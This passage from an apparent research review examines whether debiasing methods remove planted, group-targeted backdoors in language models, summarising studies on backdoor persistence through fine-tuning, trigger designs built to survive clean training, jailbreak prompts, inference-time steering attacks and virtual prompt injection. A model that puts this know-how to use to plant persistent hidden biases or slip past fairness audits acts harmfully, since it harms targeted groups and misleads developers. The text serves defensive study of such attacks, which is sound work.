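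This worked much better than data augmentation on Llama-2. The CrowS-Pairs scores fell from 60.3 to 54.1 for gender and from 67.6 to 55.6 for race. Training on gender and race alone also shifted the scores for religion, nationality and several other categories. That is encouraging because an attacker may target a group the developer never thought to include.

But HEIMAT finds a bias only if it appears in the model's answers to the prompts HEIMAT builds, and a dormant backdoor does not affect those answers.

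### Preference training

In preference training, each prompt comes with two answers, here a fair one and a stereotyped one, and the model learns to favour the fair one. Lan and colleagues mention BiasDPO and C2PO as recent methods for social bias that rely on such data. The standard loss is that of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x, a fair answer y⁺ and a stereotyped answer y⁻, it is:

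loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The two models are identical at the start, so the expression in brackets is zero. The loss falls as the model favours the fair answer more than the frozen copy does.

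The comparison with the copy of the starting model is meant to stop the model from drifting and losing other abilities. If the starting model has a backdoor, so does the copy, and the comparison might help preserve that backdoor.

Lan and colleagues object that preference datasets are expensive to write and that one fixed dataset cannot suit every model, because models have different biases. A planted disparity is an extreme case of this mismatch between dataset and model, since an attacker can choose any group and any kind of unfair answer, while annotators write examples of familiar stereotypes.

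### Tuning a small set of neurons

In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the parts of a model that already help it avoid biased answers, then train only those. These parts, which they call "neurons", are single columns of the model's attention matrices. Attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on other words in the text as it processes each one.

They use BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer. For example, a man and a woman both get hard maths questions at a job interview, and the question is which of them is good at maths. The correct choice is "can't answer". For each of six social categories, Zhang and colleagues take ten questions that the model answers without bias and ten that it answers with a stereotype. They then set each neuron's weights to zero in turn and measure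 how far the layer's output h moves:

response = ‖h without the neuron − h‖

They select neurons whose responses are similar across the ten fair answers, similar across the ten biased ones, and clearly different between the two sets.

Switching off these neurons in Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from between 67% and 76% to between 2% and 5%. Switching off random neurons lowered it by only about a tenth. Switching off the selected neurons also lowered performance on other tasks by about a third, so they are not specific to fairness.

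The training step updates only the selected neurons, using equal numbers of ambiguous questions and questions that contain the answer. Without the questions that contain the answer, the models learned to refuse too often. Zhang and colleagues compare the result with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, and with simply asking the model for an unbiased answer. They repeat the test with three kinds of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The first gives the model a malicious role, the second declares it free of ethical rules, and the third puts 100 random tokens before the question.

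The table gives accuracy on BBQ in percent.

| Model | Inputs | Original model | Fairness request | LoRA | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 70.9 | 73.3 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Jailbreak | 46.9 | 39.5 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 66.6 | 90.3 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Jailbreak | 34.5 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 76.4 | 88.0 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
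| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 49.1 | 77.2 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

The jailbreak results give some reason to hope that debiasing on clean inputs carries over to triggered ones. Jailbreak prompts resemble triggers because both are extra text, absent from the debiasing data, that makes the model more biased. The jailbreak prompt lowered accuracy by 24 to 32 points in the original models, but by only 3 to 10 in the models with tuned neurons. LoRA did about as well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on choosing the right neurons.

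The jailbreak text differs from a backdoor trigger because nobody trained these models to follow it. It weakens tendencies that the model already has, and debiasing strengthens the same tendencies. An attacker who plants a backdoor specifically trains the model to give the biased answer when the trigger appears. The jailbreak test also used the same multiple-choice format as the debiasing training. On SALAD, a benchmark with open-ended answers, tuning the selected neurons changed the fairness score by about one point at most, and LoRA lowered it by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

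Tuning selected neurons also updates only 5.7 to 12.2 million of a model's 7 to 8 billion weights, so more than 99.8% stay exactly as an attacker left them. Retraining those neurons could weaken a backdoor that happens to work by suppressing them, but it would probably not affect one that works through other parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried updating every weight, but that cut general ability to about 30%.

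### A debiased classifier trained on poisoned data

One experiment, in *Beyond Detection* (Liang, Payani and colleagues, 2023), comes close to a direct test. It used the FABLE attack on two abuse classifiers based on BERT, an ordinary one and one with adversarial debiasing. In adversarial debiasing, a second network learns to predict the group from the classifier's output, and the classifier learns to make that prediction fail.

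The table gives the statistical parity and equal opportunity gaps before and after poisoning, in percentage points.

| Data | Classifier | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (race) | Plain | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Jigsaw (race) | Debiased | 1.1 → 11.2 | 1.5 → 16.0 |
| Sexist Tweets (gender) | Plain | 6.6 → 8.4 | 11.5 → 19.5 |
| Sexist Tweets (gender) | Debiased | 10.8 → 19.2 | 10.1 → 16.5 |

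Debiasing did not keep the gaps low on either dataset. On Jigsaw, the debiased classifier was far less fair than the plain one, and on the tweets the result was mixed.

However, Liang and colleagues do not say whether their test inputs contained the trigger, so these gaps could have been measured in the poisoned model on inputs without it. The Jigsaw classifiers were also very weak. The debiased classifier was 72.7% accurate before the attack, while labelling every comment in that dataset harmless would be about 72.6% accurate. It may have flagged almost nothing, which alone would make its original gap small. I would conclude from this only that a small gap before poisoning is no protection, not that debiasing makes a classifier easier to attack.

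### What later training did to group-specific backdoors

Luo and Shu measured the triggered gap in their image-and-text models before and after further training. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, the backdoor targeted women and made the model answer "melanoma". On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it targeted men and made the model report an enlarged heart.

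They split each dataset into three parts by body region or type of X-ray. The attacker planted the backdoor using the first part and released the model. A user then fine-tuned it on clean data from the other two parts in turn, using LoRA or one of two related methods, O-LoRA and SEFE, both designed to reduce forgetting of earlier tasks.

Luo and Shu compared three attacks. Two were adapted from earlier work, BadFair, which was built for text classifiers, and TrojFair, a similar attack built for image classifiers, so the figures for those two do not describe the original systems. The third attack, their own, is designed to withstand later training. It groups triggered inputs from the target group tightly together in the model's internal representations, away from the clean ones. It also simulates future fine-tuning on similar data and adjusts the trigger to rely on whatever survives it.

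The table gives the triggered gap in percentage points, with ranges across the three fine-tuning methods.

| Data | Attack | At release | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | BadFair | 55.7 | 7.8–12.8 | 5.9–7.3 |
| HAM10000 | TrojFair | 64.3 | 14.1–21.0 | 8.8–10.1 |
| HAM10000 | Luo and Shu | 49.2 | 28.0–32.6 | 27.6–33.0 |
| CheXpert | BadFair | 32.1 | 4.7–6.7 | 1.6–3.6 |
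| CheXpert | TrojFair | 34.1 | 4.2–10.8 | 1.0–7.7 |
| CheXpert | Luo and Shu | 22.7 | 16.5–17.2 | 13.7–15.3 |

Two rounds of ordinary training removed most of the gap from BadFair and TrojFair, although the user knew nothing about the trigger or the target group. Training removed between a third and just under half of the gap from Luo and Shu's attack. On HAM10000, nearly all of that reduction came in the first update, so more of the same training might not have helped.

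The test sets seem to be small. The HAM10000 percentages for their attack fit a final test set of 77 women and 133 men, in which case a 31-point gap would have a standard error of about 6 points. The disparity does persist after fine-tuning, but the differences between fine-tuning methods may be sampling noise.

With LoRA on HAM10000, Luo and Shu's model classified 11% of triggered images of women correctly at release and 62% after two updates. For men, accuracy rose from 60% to 93%. The later training therefore repaired much of the damage to accuracy for women, and the gap stayed large partly because accuracy for men also rose.

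On CheXpert, a trigger can still work even when the gap is small. After two updates with SEFE, TrojFair's triggered gap was only 0.97 points, but the model was right on just 36% of triggered X-rays for men and 37% for women, compared with 63% and 55% of clean ones. Luo and Shu describe the older backdoors as completely erased, but in this case the trigger seems to have stopped distinguishing between men and women while still lowering accuracy for both. Some of the loss might come from the image pattern itself, which could confuse even a model with no backdoor, and Luo and Shu don't report testing one.

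Further training can widen the triggered gap. On DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, the gap on HAM10000 grew from 12 points at release to about 70 after two updates, while overall accuracy on triggered images rose from 32% to about 48%. Clean training apparently restored the model's accuracy for men but did little or nothing for women.

The clean gap changed differently. At release, it was 8.4 points on HAM10000 for Luo and Shu's attack and about as large for the other two, so an ordinary fairness audit could have flagged the model. But the audit would have suggested the wrong direction of bias, because the model was more accurate for women on clean images. After two updates, the gap was between 0.6 and 1.5 points, though a second table for what appear to be the same runs gives values up to 1.9. On CheXpert, the gap was 5.4 points at release and still as high as 5.2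 at the end with LoRA.

On HAM10000, further training with LoRA cut the clean gap from 8.4 points to 0.6, which would look to a developer like successful debiasing, but the triggered gap was still 30.9 points.

### Filtering, pruning and replaying old data

Luo and Shu also tested two general defences against their attack. One, spectral signatures, filters training data by looking for examples whose internal representations lie unusually far from the rest, on the theory that poisoned examples stand out. It lowered the attack success rate on the target group from 63.7% to 57.7% at release, but the rate was 89.6% after two updates. The triggered gap under this defence rose from 7.7 to 16.1 points.

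Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be using them. Removing 30% of neurons did more than filtering. After two updates, it cut the attack's success rate on the target group from 94.8% to 76.6% and the triggered gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points. Luo and Shu argue that 5.7 points is still more than a fairness audit would normally accept. But because the attack still succeeds on 76.6% of the target group, a 5.7-point gap probably means the trigger harms the other group almost as much.

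The starting gap of 14.6 points does not match the gaps of 27.6 to 33.0 points in their main results. It is closer to their figures for Qwen2.5-VL, another model they tested, so the defence test may have used that model.

Luo and Shu's result for experience replay has a similar problem. Experience replay mixes some old training examples into each update so that the model doesn't forget earlier tasks. Luo and Shu report that it raised the final triggered gap to 71.3 points, compared with 58 to 69 for the other fine-tuning methods. But their main table gives those other methods 27.6 to 33.0 points on the same model and data, so the size of the effect is doubtful. A separate experiment on text models did also find that replay preserves a backdoor.

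### Why some backdoors outlast fine-tuning

A hidden behaviour is harder to train away than an open one. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) fine-tuned chat models to answer harmful requests, which the models then did 80% to 100% of the time. Retraining on as few as 20 examples of refusals reduced that to between 0% and 6%. Cao and colleagues report that the harmful behaviour could survive this retraining when it depended on a trigger. A backdoored model already refuses when the trigger is absent, so it learns less from the refusal examples than an openly misbehaving model, which gets them wrong. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues likewise reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can persist through safety training.

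Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared four kinds of backdoor in small text models. Each backdoor made the model refuse to answer, whichever group the text concerned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for the same task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and after that on programming and maths problems with some of the film reviews mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate in percent at release and after each round of fine-tuning.

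| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (fixed trigger) | 100 → 70 → 10 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| BadNet-CE (trigger optimised for success) | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit (direct edit of the weights) | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan (trigger optimised to last) | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

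The simple backdoors mostly faded under clean training. BadEdit never worked especially well, but the training barely weakened it on the two larger models, even though it was not designed to persist. P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues' own attack, survived almost perfectly.

Their explanation involves gradients, the directions in which training moves a model to reduce a loss. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data and g_b the gradient of the loss that rewards the backdoor. After one small training step of size η on clean data, the backdoor loss changes by approximately:

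change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · ‖g_b‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos(g_b, g_c)

A training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions (a positive cosine), weakens it when they point in opposite directions (a negative cosine), and has almost no effect on it when the cosine is zero. P-Trojan selects its trigger to make the cosine large, and reached 0.60, compared with 0.20 for BadNet.

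This can't be the whole explanation, because a cosine of 0.20 is still positive. The approximation therefore predicts that clean training should slightly strengthen BadNet, but its success rate on the smallest model fell from 100% to 70%. The approximation holds only for one small step, and the gradients change as training goes on. Cui and colleagues also compare the gradients only at the model's last layer.

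Replay helped the P-Trojan backdoor survive further training. When the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B left out the film reviews, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the reviews also fell, to 81%. With the reviews mixed in, the success rate was 100% and accuracy was 88%. Freezing part of the model kept them at 100% and 95%, but the model scored only 9.8% on the programming problems.

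Developers want to remove a bias without damaging anything else. LoRA, updating only small sets of neurons, and using frozen copies all help with this, but any of them might also protect a backdoor. Updating every weight, which did so much damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, might have been more likely to remove one.

Fine-tuning can also change what a trigger does. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) reports on backdoored language models that were fine-tuned as classifiers for new tasks. One classifier with 14 categories put 99.95% of inputs containing the trigger into a single category, compared with only about 15% of clean inputs. If a group-specific backdoor changed in the same way, a developer who tested only for the original harm could miss the new one.

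### Would training for fairness do better?

Neither Luo and Shu nor Cui and colleagues designed their later training to improve fairness. Training with a debiasing loss might work better or worse than training on ordinary data. One way to think about this is to replace the clean loss with the debiasing loss in the approximation above.

Debiasing examples are about demographic groups, so they use the features that a group-specific backdoor needs to recognise its target, which maths problems mostly don't. If the backdoor shares some of the mechanisms the model ordinarily uses to stereotype, the gradients for debiasing and for the backdoor may well point in opposite directions, and debiasing would weaken the backdoor faster than ordinary training does. Debiasing data would also tend to differ from what the attacker prepared for. Luo and Shu assume that the attacker knows the field the user will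 fine-tune the model in. When they tested the skin-lesion backdoor on images from a different group of patients, the average final gap was only 4.8 points on LLaVA and 8.8 on DeepSeek-VL. They suggest that fine-tuning on unfamiliar data may disrupt the backdoor more.

Attackers usually keep the gap on clean prompts small, as Xue and colleagues did. If a model gives matching answers to every pair of clean prompts, the paired-prompt loss is zero. That is the loss's minimum, so its gradient is also zero and training on it doesn't change the model. In practice, the model will have some ordinary biases, and correcting them will move the weights a little. But the fairer the model already looks, the less the weights will move, and many recent models look quite fair.

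I find the second argument more convincing for a backdoor that an attacker has designed to last. A cruder one may well disappear, but perhaps only because the developer trained the model for long enough, whatever the data. To test this, one could train one copy of a backdoored model on debiasing data and another for just as long on neutral text. If the triggered gap and the success rates fell equally in both copies, the fairness data would have added nothing to the effect of further training.

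## Debiasing by editing what the model represents about groups

A developer can try to debias a model without retraining it by changing the information about groups that the model computes while producing an answer. That information can be present even when the answers look fair.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether three small open-weight models represent users' expertise differently depending on their demographic group. They asked each model work-related questions, added a phrase about the user's race, gender or income, and measured how far the model's internal state leaned towards "expert" rather than "novice". They report that the lean changed with race and gender, although the reading level of the answers barely did. This evidence is weak, because one of the paper's captions says that the race and gender differences were not significant.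 The internal state clearly affects decisions, though. When they pushed Llama 3 8B towards "novice" while it screened résumés, the share of candidates it would hire fell from 95.3% to 41.2%.

### Finding a group direction and neutralising it

The numbers a layer computes for a token, called its activations, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about men and texts about women tend to fall in different regions of that space, the line joining their two averages is a gender direction. A point's position along that line is a clue to gender, and an edit can move the point to a position that indicates neither gender.

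An early method, from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) in *Null It Out*, trains a simple classifier to predict the group, erases the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats the process. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, work from averages instead. For each layer, let r₊ be the average activation over texts about one group (people with typically White names, say) and r₋ the average over similar texts about the other. Leaving out one scaling step, the edit is:

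u = (r₊ − r₋) / ‖r₊ − r₋‖

b = ½ · (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

Here u is the group direction, with length 1. The product v · u is the position of an activation v along that direction, and b is the point halfway between the two groups' averages. The edit replaces v with v′, which has position b along u and is otherwise the same as v.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with r₊ = (4, 5) and r₋ = (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along u, and their midpoint is b = 3.9. Now take two résumés that differ only in the name, with activations (5, 3) and (2, −1), which lie at 5.4 and 0.4 along u. The edit moves the first back by 1.5 and the second forward by 3.5, so both end up at (4.1, 1.8). A later layer that receives only this point produces the same output for both candidates.

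A simpler option is to set the position to zero rather than to b. That would move the first résumé's activation by 5.4 instead of 1.5, and larger moves probably do more damage. In early trials, zeroing left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The scaling step divides each coordinate of r₊ − r₋ by its standard deviation. This changes the direction, so the two groups' averages move closer together but may not become equal. Karvonen and Marks apply the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

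### Fairness instructions that failed in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on hiring decisions. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers, varied the name and pronouns to signal that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman, and had each model decide whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four fairness instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a long statement on equal opportunity.

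With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name (Meta), the job's location and text from the company's careers page to the prompts. The table gives the race gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A minus sign again means the model favoured Black-named candidates.

| Model | Short prompt | With company text | With company text, after editing |
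|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 |

Gender gaps were mostly smaller and followed the same pattern. The largest average gap left after editing was in Mistral, at 2.4 points in favour of women.

Some gaps under individual instructions were larger than the averages. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, compared with 3.6 before editing, while under another it favoured men by 3.2. A gap of 5.4 points is only 12 decisions out of 222, so part of this may be chance.

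Editing brought the interview rates for the two groups together, but a developer could not have predicted what the shared rate would be. Mistral's interview rate was 34% for White-named candidates and 46% for Black-named candidates before editing, and 33% for both afterward. Gemma-3 12B's rates went from 48% and 59% to 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that does not explain why Gemma's rates for both groups ended up higher than either starting rate.

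The edit cost Gemma-3 12B 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the other models between 0.1 and 1.1.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and instead made each candidate a member of an alumni group, either at a historically Black college or at Georgetown or Emory. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by an average of 7.6 points. After editing, Gemma favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by about 2 points, and Mistral favoured them by about 1 point. The directions used for editing came from invented scenarios that signalled race in other ways, so they seem to capture race fairly generally.

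### Context as an unplanted trigger

Meta's company text had much the same effect as a trigger, although nobody had trained the models to react this way. The models looked fair until the prompt included that text, and an auditor who used only short prompts would have missed the difference.

The same text produced average race gaps of between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. The gaps were smaller when the models had to give reasons first (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet), but grew again when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, but similar gaps remained, so it is unclear what in the text causes them. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated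 search that found matching biases on the same dataset, with women favoured in five of seven models.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores, and it can favour the opposite groups. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 20 job titles, they wrote one advertisement with inclusive wording and another with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Non-White candidates' scores were lower with the "cultural fit" wording. Wording about competition and dominance lowered women's scores, but those advertisements also had different job titles, which may explain part of the effect.

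The Meta result is encouraging for editing. Karvonen and Marks found their directions in short scenarios with no company text, and the edit still worked when that text was present. A developer who doesn't know the trigger likewise needs an edit that works on prompts unlike those used to find the directions. The edit will do so only if the disparity depends on the group information it removes, which is likely for a bias learned in ordinary training but less certain for one an attacker planted.

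### What editing should do to a planted disparity

Nobody seems to have tried this kind of edit on a backdoor aimed at one group, so the argument here is an inference from how such edits and backdoors work.

Suppose a backdoored model adds two signals, one for the trigger and one for the group, and gives the attacker's answer if the total exceeds 2. Let T be 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and let g be 1 for the target group and −1 for everyone else. The edit sets g to 0 for all inputs. The table shows two possible rules.

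| Input | Total under 3T + 1.5g | Total under 1.5T + g |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, with trigger | 4.5 (attack works) | 2.5 (attack works) |
| Other groups, with trigger | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Target group, no trigger | 1.5 | 1 |
| Other groups, no trigger | −1.5 | −1 |
| Any group, with trigger, after editing | 3 (attack works) | 1.5 |

The edit closes the gap between groups on triggered inputs under both rules, but it disables the backdoor only under 1.5T + g. Under 3T + 1.5g, the backdoor now harms every group. In BadFair's case, a classifier that had missed most triggered abuse of Jewish people would then miss most triggered abuse of any religious group.

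The two rules give the same answers until someone edits the model, so a developer can't tell in advance which outcome to expect. A developer who knows the trigger can find out afterwards by measuring the attack success rate for each group, but one who doesn't would see a small gap on clean inputs in either case and might well conclude that the edit had worked.

### How group information could get past the edit

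The edit removes one direction per attribute, but a model may also be able to identify the group in other ways. Suppose the target group's activations are +2 or −2 on some coordinate, equally often, and everyone else's are 0. Both averages are 0, so subtracting them gives no direction to remove, yet a model could still identify the group by how far the coordinate is from 0.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that flexible classifiers can easily recover such attributes after linear erasure. Their method compresses each activation while making the result statistically independent of the group. On short biographies, classifiers working from the compressed activations identified gender about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". They still identified profession about 74% of the time, down from about 80%.

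That method is much more thorough, but it is harder to use while a model is generating text. When Simai and colleagues applied it to toxicity and put the rebuilt activations back into a language model, the model produced unusable text. They instead added a correction to the original activation, which probably leaves more of the unwanted information in place.

A backdoor might also have its own representation of the group. Evidence from backdoors that switch a model's output language is mixed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one in an 8-billion-parameter model and finds the planted signal in a separate part of the activation space from the model's ordinary representation of language. A defence that searched only the ordinary representation would miss it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that triggers partly reuse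 the attention heads (small units within a layer) that normally handle language, with an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical sets of heads. Both findings could be right, because the same heads might carry two signals along different directions.

Other backdoors also provide some evidence of shared directions. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove the backdoor's own direction once they know the trigger. They found that this direction overlapped with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests.

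An edit can also come too late, because changing the group direction in later layers does nothing if an early layer has already combined the group with the trigger and passed on only the result. Editing every layer makes this less likely, though a single layer could still combine the two before its output is edited. In Luo and Shu's models, triggered images of women formed their own cluster. This may be such a combined signal, and a gender direction computed from clean images may not point towards it. If an early edit changes only some tokens, later layers can partly undo it by drawing on the others, as Simai and colleagues report.

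In other cases, the group is hard to separate from the subject matter. A résumé reads much the same under a different name, but a comment about Jewish people may mention synagogues or a familiar conspiracy theory, and a moderation model needs those details to judge whether the comment is abusive. Removing everything that reveals the group would also remove those details. In *Null It Out*, erasure reduced accuracy more when the group and the correct label were strongly correlated. Simai and colleagues caution that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee", partly because group information can be mixed up with information the task requires.

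The developer must also choose which attribute to edit. Karvonen and Marks computed directions only for Black versus White and male versus female, and editing these would do little to counter a backdoor that targets a religious group.

### Using the same access to add bias

Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations instead of neutralising that direction. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses it to test how a model's decisions change as its activations move in small steps along a gender or race direction.

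Such a test might expose a backdoor even when the trigger is absent. Under the rule 3T + 1.5g, raising g from 1 to 1.4 takes the total past 2 even though T is 0. A real backdoor may not combine its signals this simply, and nobody seems to have tried this test either.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, used steering to make diffusion language models less fair. These models fill in a passage over many rounds instead of writing it word by word. In the paper's scenario, the attacker controls part of the software that runs the model and steers its activations towards one group while the model generates its answer, without changing the weights or the user's prompt.

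LLaDA-8B should not pick either group on ambiguous BBQ questions, but it chose the attacker's target group 1.8 points more often than the alternative group before the attack and 16.7 points more often during it. On a benchmark about social stigma, its share of stigmatising answers rose from 17.6% to 58.1%. The BBQ gap grew by about 20 points on one other model and 4 on another.

This isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far, because the bias is not in the weights and no trigger switches it on. But an audit of the model file would also miss it, because the file on its own is as fair as it looks.

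Hashmi and colleagues also reversed the attack to suppress bias, which held the gap at 0.2 points. The gap was only 1.8 points to begin with, so this is little evidence that the method could remove a large one.

Karvonen and Marks's edit likewise runs while the model generates its answer. Anyone who controls the software running the model could switch the edit off, or use the same directions to favour a group, without changing the weights. Testing the running system is therefore more likely to catch this than inspecting the weights. In the main attack on LLaDA-8B, the share of answers that correctly declined to pick a group fell from 76.3% to 48.1%, and invalid outputs rose from none to 7.8%.

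## Fairness instructions and output filters

Retraining a model or editing its activations requires access to its internals, which many organisations lack because they send text to another company's model and get text back. They can still add a fairness instruction to each prompt or check each answer before using it. Neither step removes a backdoor, so these steps protect against one only if the instruction stops the trigger from working or the check catches the resulting answer.

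### Asking a model to be fair

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested three ways of prompting a model to avoid bias. The first ends the prompt with a phrase that introduces "the answer that does not contain bias". The second has the model answer, then answer again with the bias removed, a technique from *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024). The third has the model reason step by step about how to avoid stereotypes.

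The experiments used BBQ, a benchmark in which some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "can't tell", and others come with a text that contains the answer. The table gives percentages for each model with no fairness request and with the request that most improved its answers to the ambiguous questions.

| Model | Request | Ambiguous: correct | Answer in text: correct | Answer in text: "can't tell" |
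|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 44.9 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | Step by step | 62.0 | 32.7 | 43.3 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 35.9 | 77.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Closing phrase | 90.0 | 17.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 78.6 | 89.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 98.0 | 71.5 | 26.8 |

All three models answered "can't tell" more often, whether or not it was right. Mistral's high score on ambiguous questions is misleading, because the model also stopped answering most of the questions it could have answered.

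BBQ's own bias score hides this problem. It has two parts:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "can't tell") − 1

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy on ambiguous questions) × s

Suppose 60% of the answers that pick a person are stereotyped, so s is 0.2. A model that is right on 36% of ambiguous questions scores 0.128, and one that is right on 90% scores 0.02. The score falls by more than four fifths even though 60% of the answers that pick a person are still stereotyped.

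Something close to this happened in the experiment. When Mistral picked a person in an ambiguous question, it chose the stereotyped one 60% of the time without the request and 56% with it. For GPT-3.5 the share rose from 60% to 64%, although with the request it picked a person in only 2% of cases.

When Yang and colleagues also removed the "can't tell" option, the request made Mistral's choices almost even, at 47.0% stereotyped and 45.6% anti-stereotyped, compared with 57.3% and 41.6% without it. This looks more like real debiasing, but accuracy on questions answered in the text fell from 87.8% to 66.4%, so the model may partly have started guessing, which would also even out its choices.

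A fairness instruction relies on the model's ability to recognise bias. To test this ability, Yang and colleagues showed each model a text, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was biased. Llama-2 7B labelled over 90% of the unbiased content as biased. On questions about physical appearance, its probability of answering "yes" was 99.4% for stereotyped answers and 96.6% for correct ones. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, at 89.2% and 78.9%. A model that labels nearly everything as biased has little basis for choosing an unbiased answer, so "can't tell" is the safe reply.

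These are old models, and newer ones probably judge bias better. In a smaller test on the more recent Mistral Small 24B, results depended on the wording. Without a "can't tell" option, one fairness instruction lowered the stereotyped share of its choices only from 64% to 60%, while the closing phrase lowered it to 47%. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise reports that no prompting strategy consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over. Similarly, fairness instructions failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests once the prompt included company text.

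### Prompts written to elicit bias

A fairness instruction has to counteract other prompts that push a model towards bias. In *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models requests for biased content about race, gender or religion. They sent each request on its own and with three additions. The first was an instruction to open with an agreeable phrase, the second was an instruction not to refuse in the usual ways, and the third was a string of apparently meaningless characters found by an automated search. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was biased.

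They then tried adding a warning to the prompt, worded differently for each attack. The table shows the share of biased answers, averaged over all ten models and three kinds of bias.

| Addition to the request | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| Agreeable opening | 39% | 28% |
| Ban on refusing | 42% | 30% |
| Meaningless string | 44% | 39% |

The rate varied widely between models. GPT-4's never exceeded 14%, while Pythia 6.9B, which has had no safety training, reached 90%. On average, the warning cancelled the effect of the two attacks written in plain English but only about a third of the effect of the meaningless string.

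The string is the closest of the three to a backdoor trigger, since nothing in its meaning calls for a biased response. The warning for it included an instruction to ignore garbled text, which a defender would not normally know to include. If the trigger were an ordinary phrase, there would be no garbled text to ignore. The models in this test also had no backdoor, so a warning might be even less effective against a response that an attacker had trained into the weights.

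### A fairness instruction against a planted bias

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) comes closest to a direct test. Its attack trains a model to behave as if every prompt on one topic, the trigger, included an instruction that the user never wrote. Poisoning 1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 44.5% in Alpaca 7B, an early open-weight model.

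Asking Alpaca to answer accurately and avoid bias had nearly no effect on its planted opinions. On a poisoned GPT-3.5, the same request lowered the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. The clean model's rate was 0.5%, so the request removed about 60% of the planted effect. These results apply to demographic disparities only by analogy, because they measure opinions about a politician.

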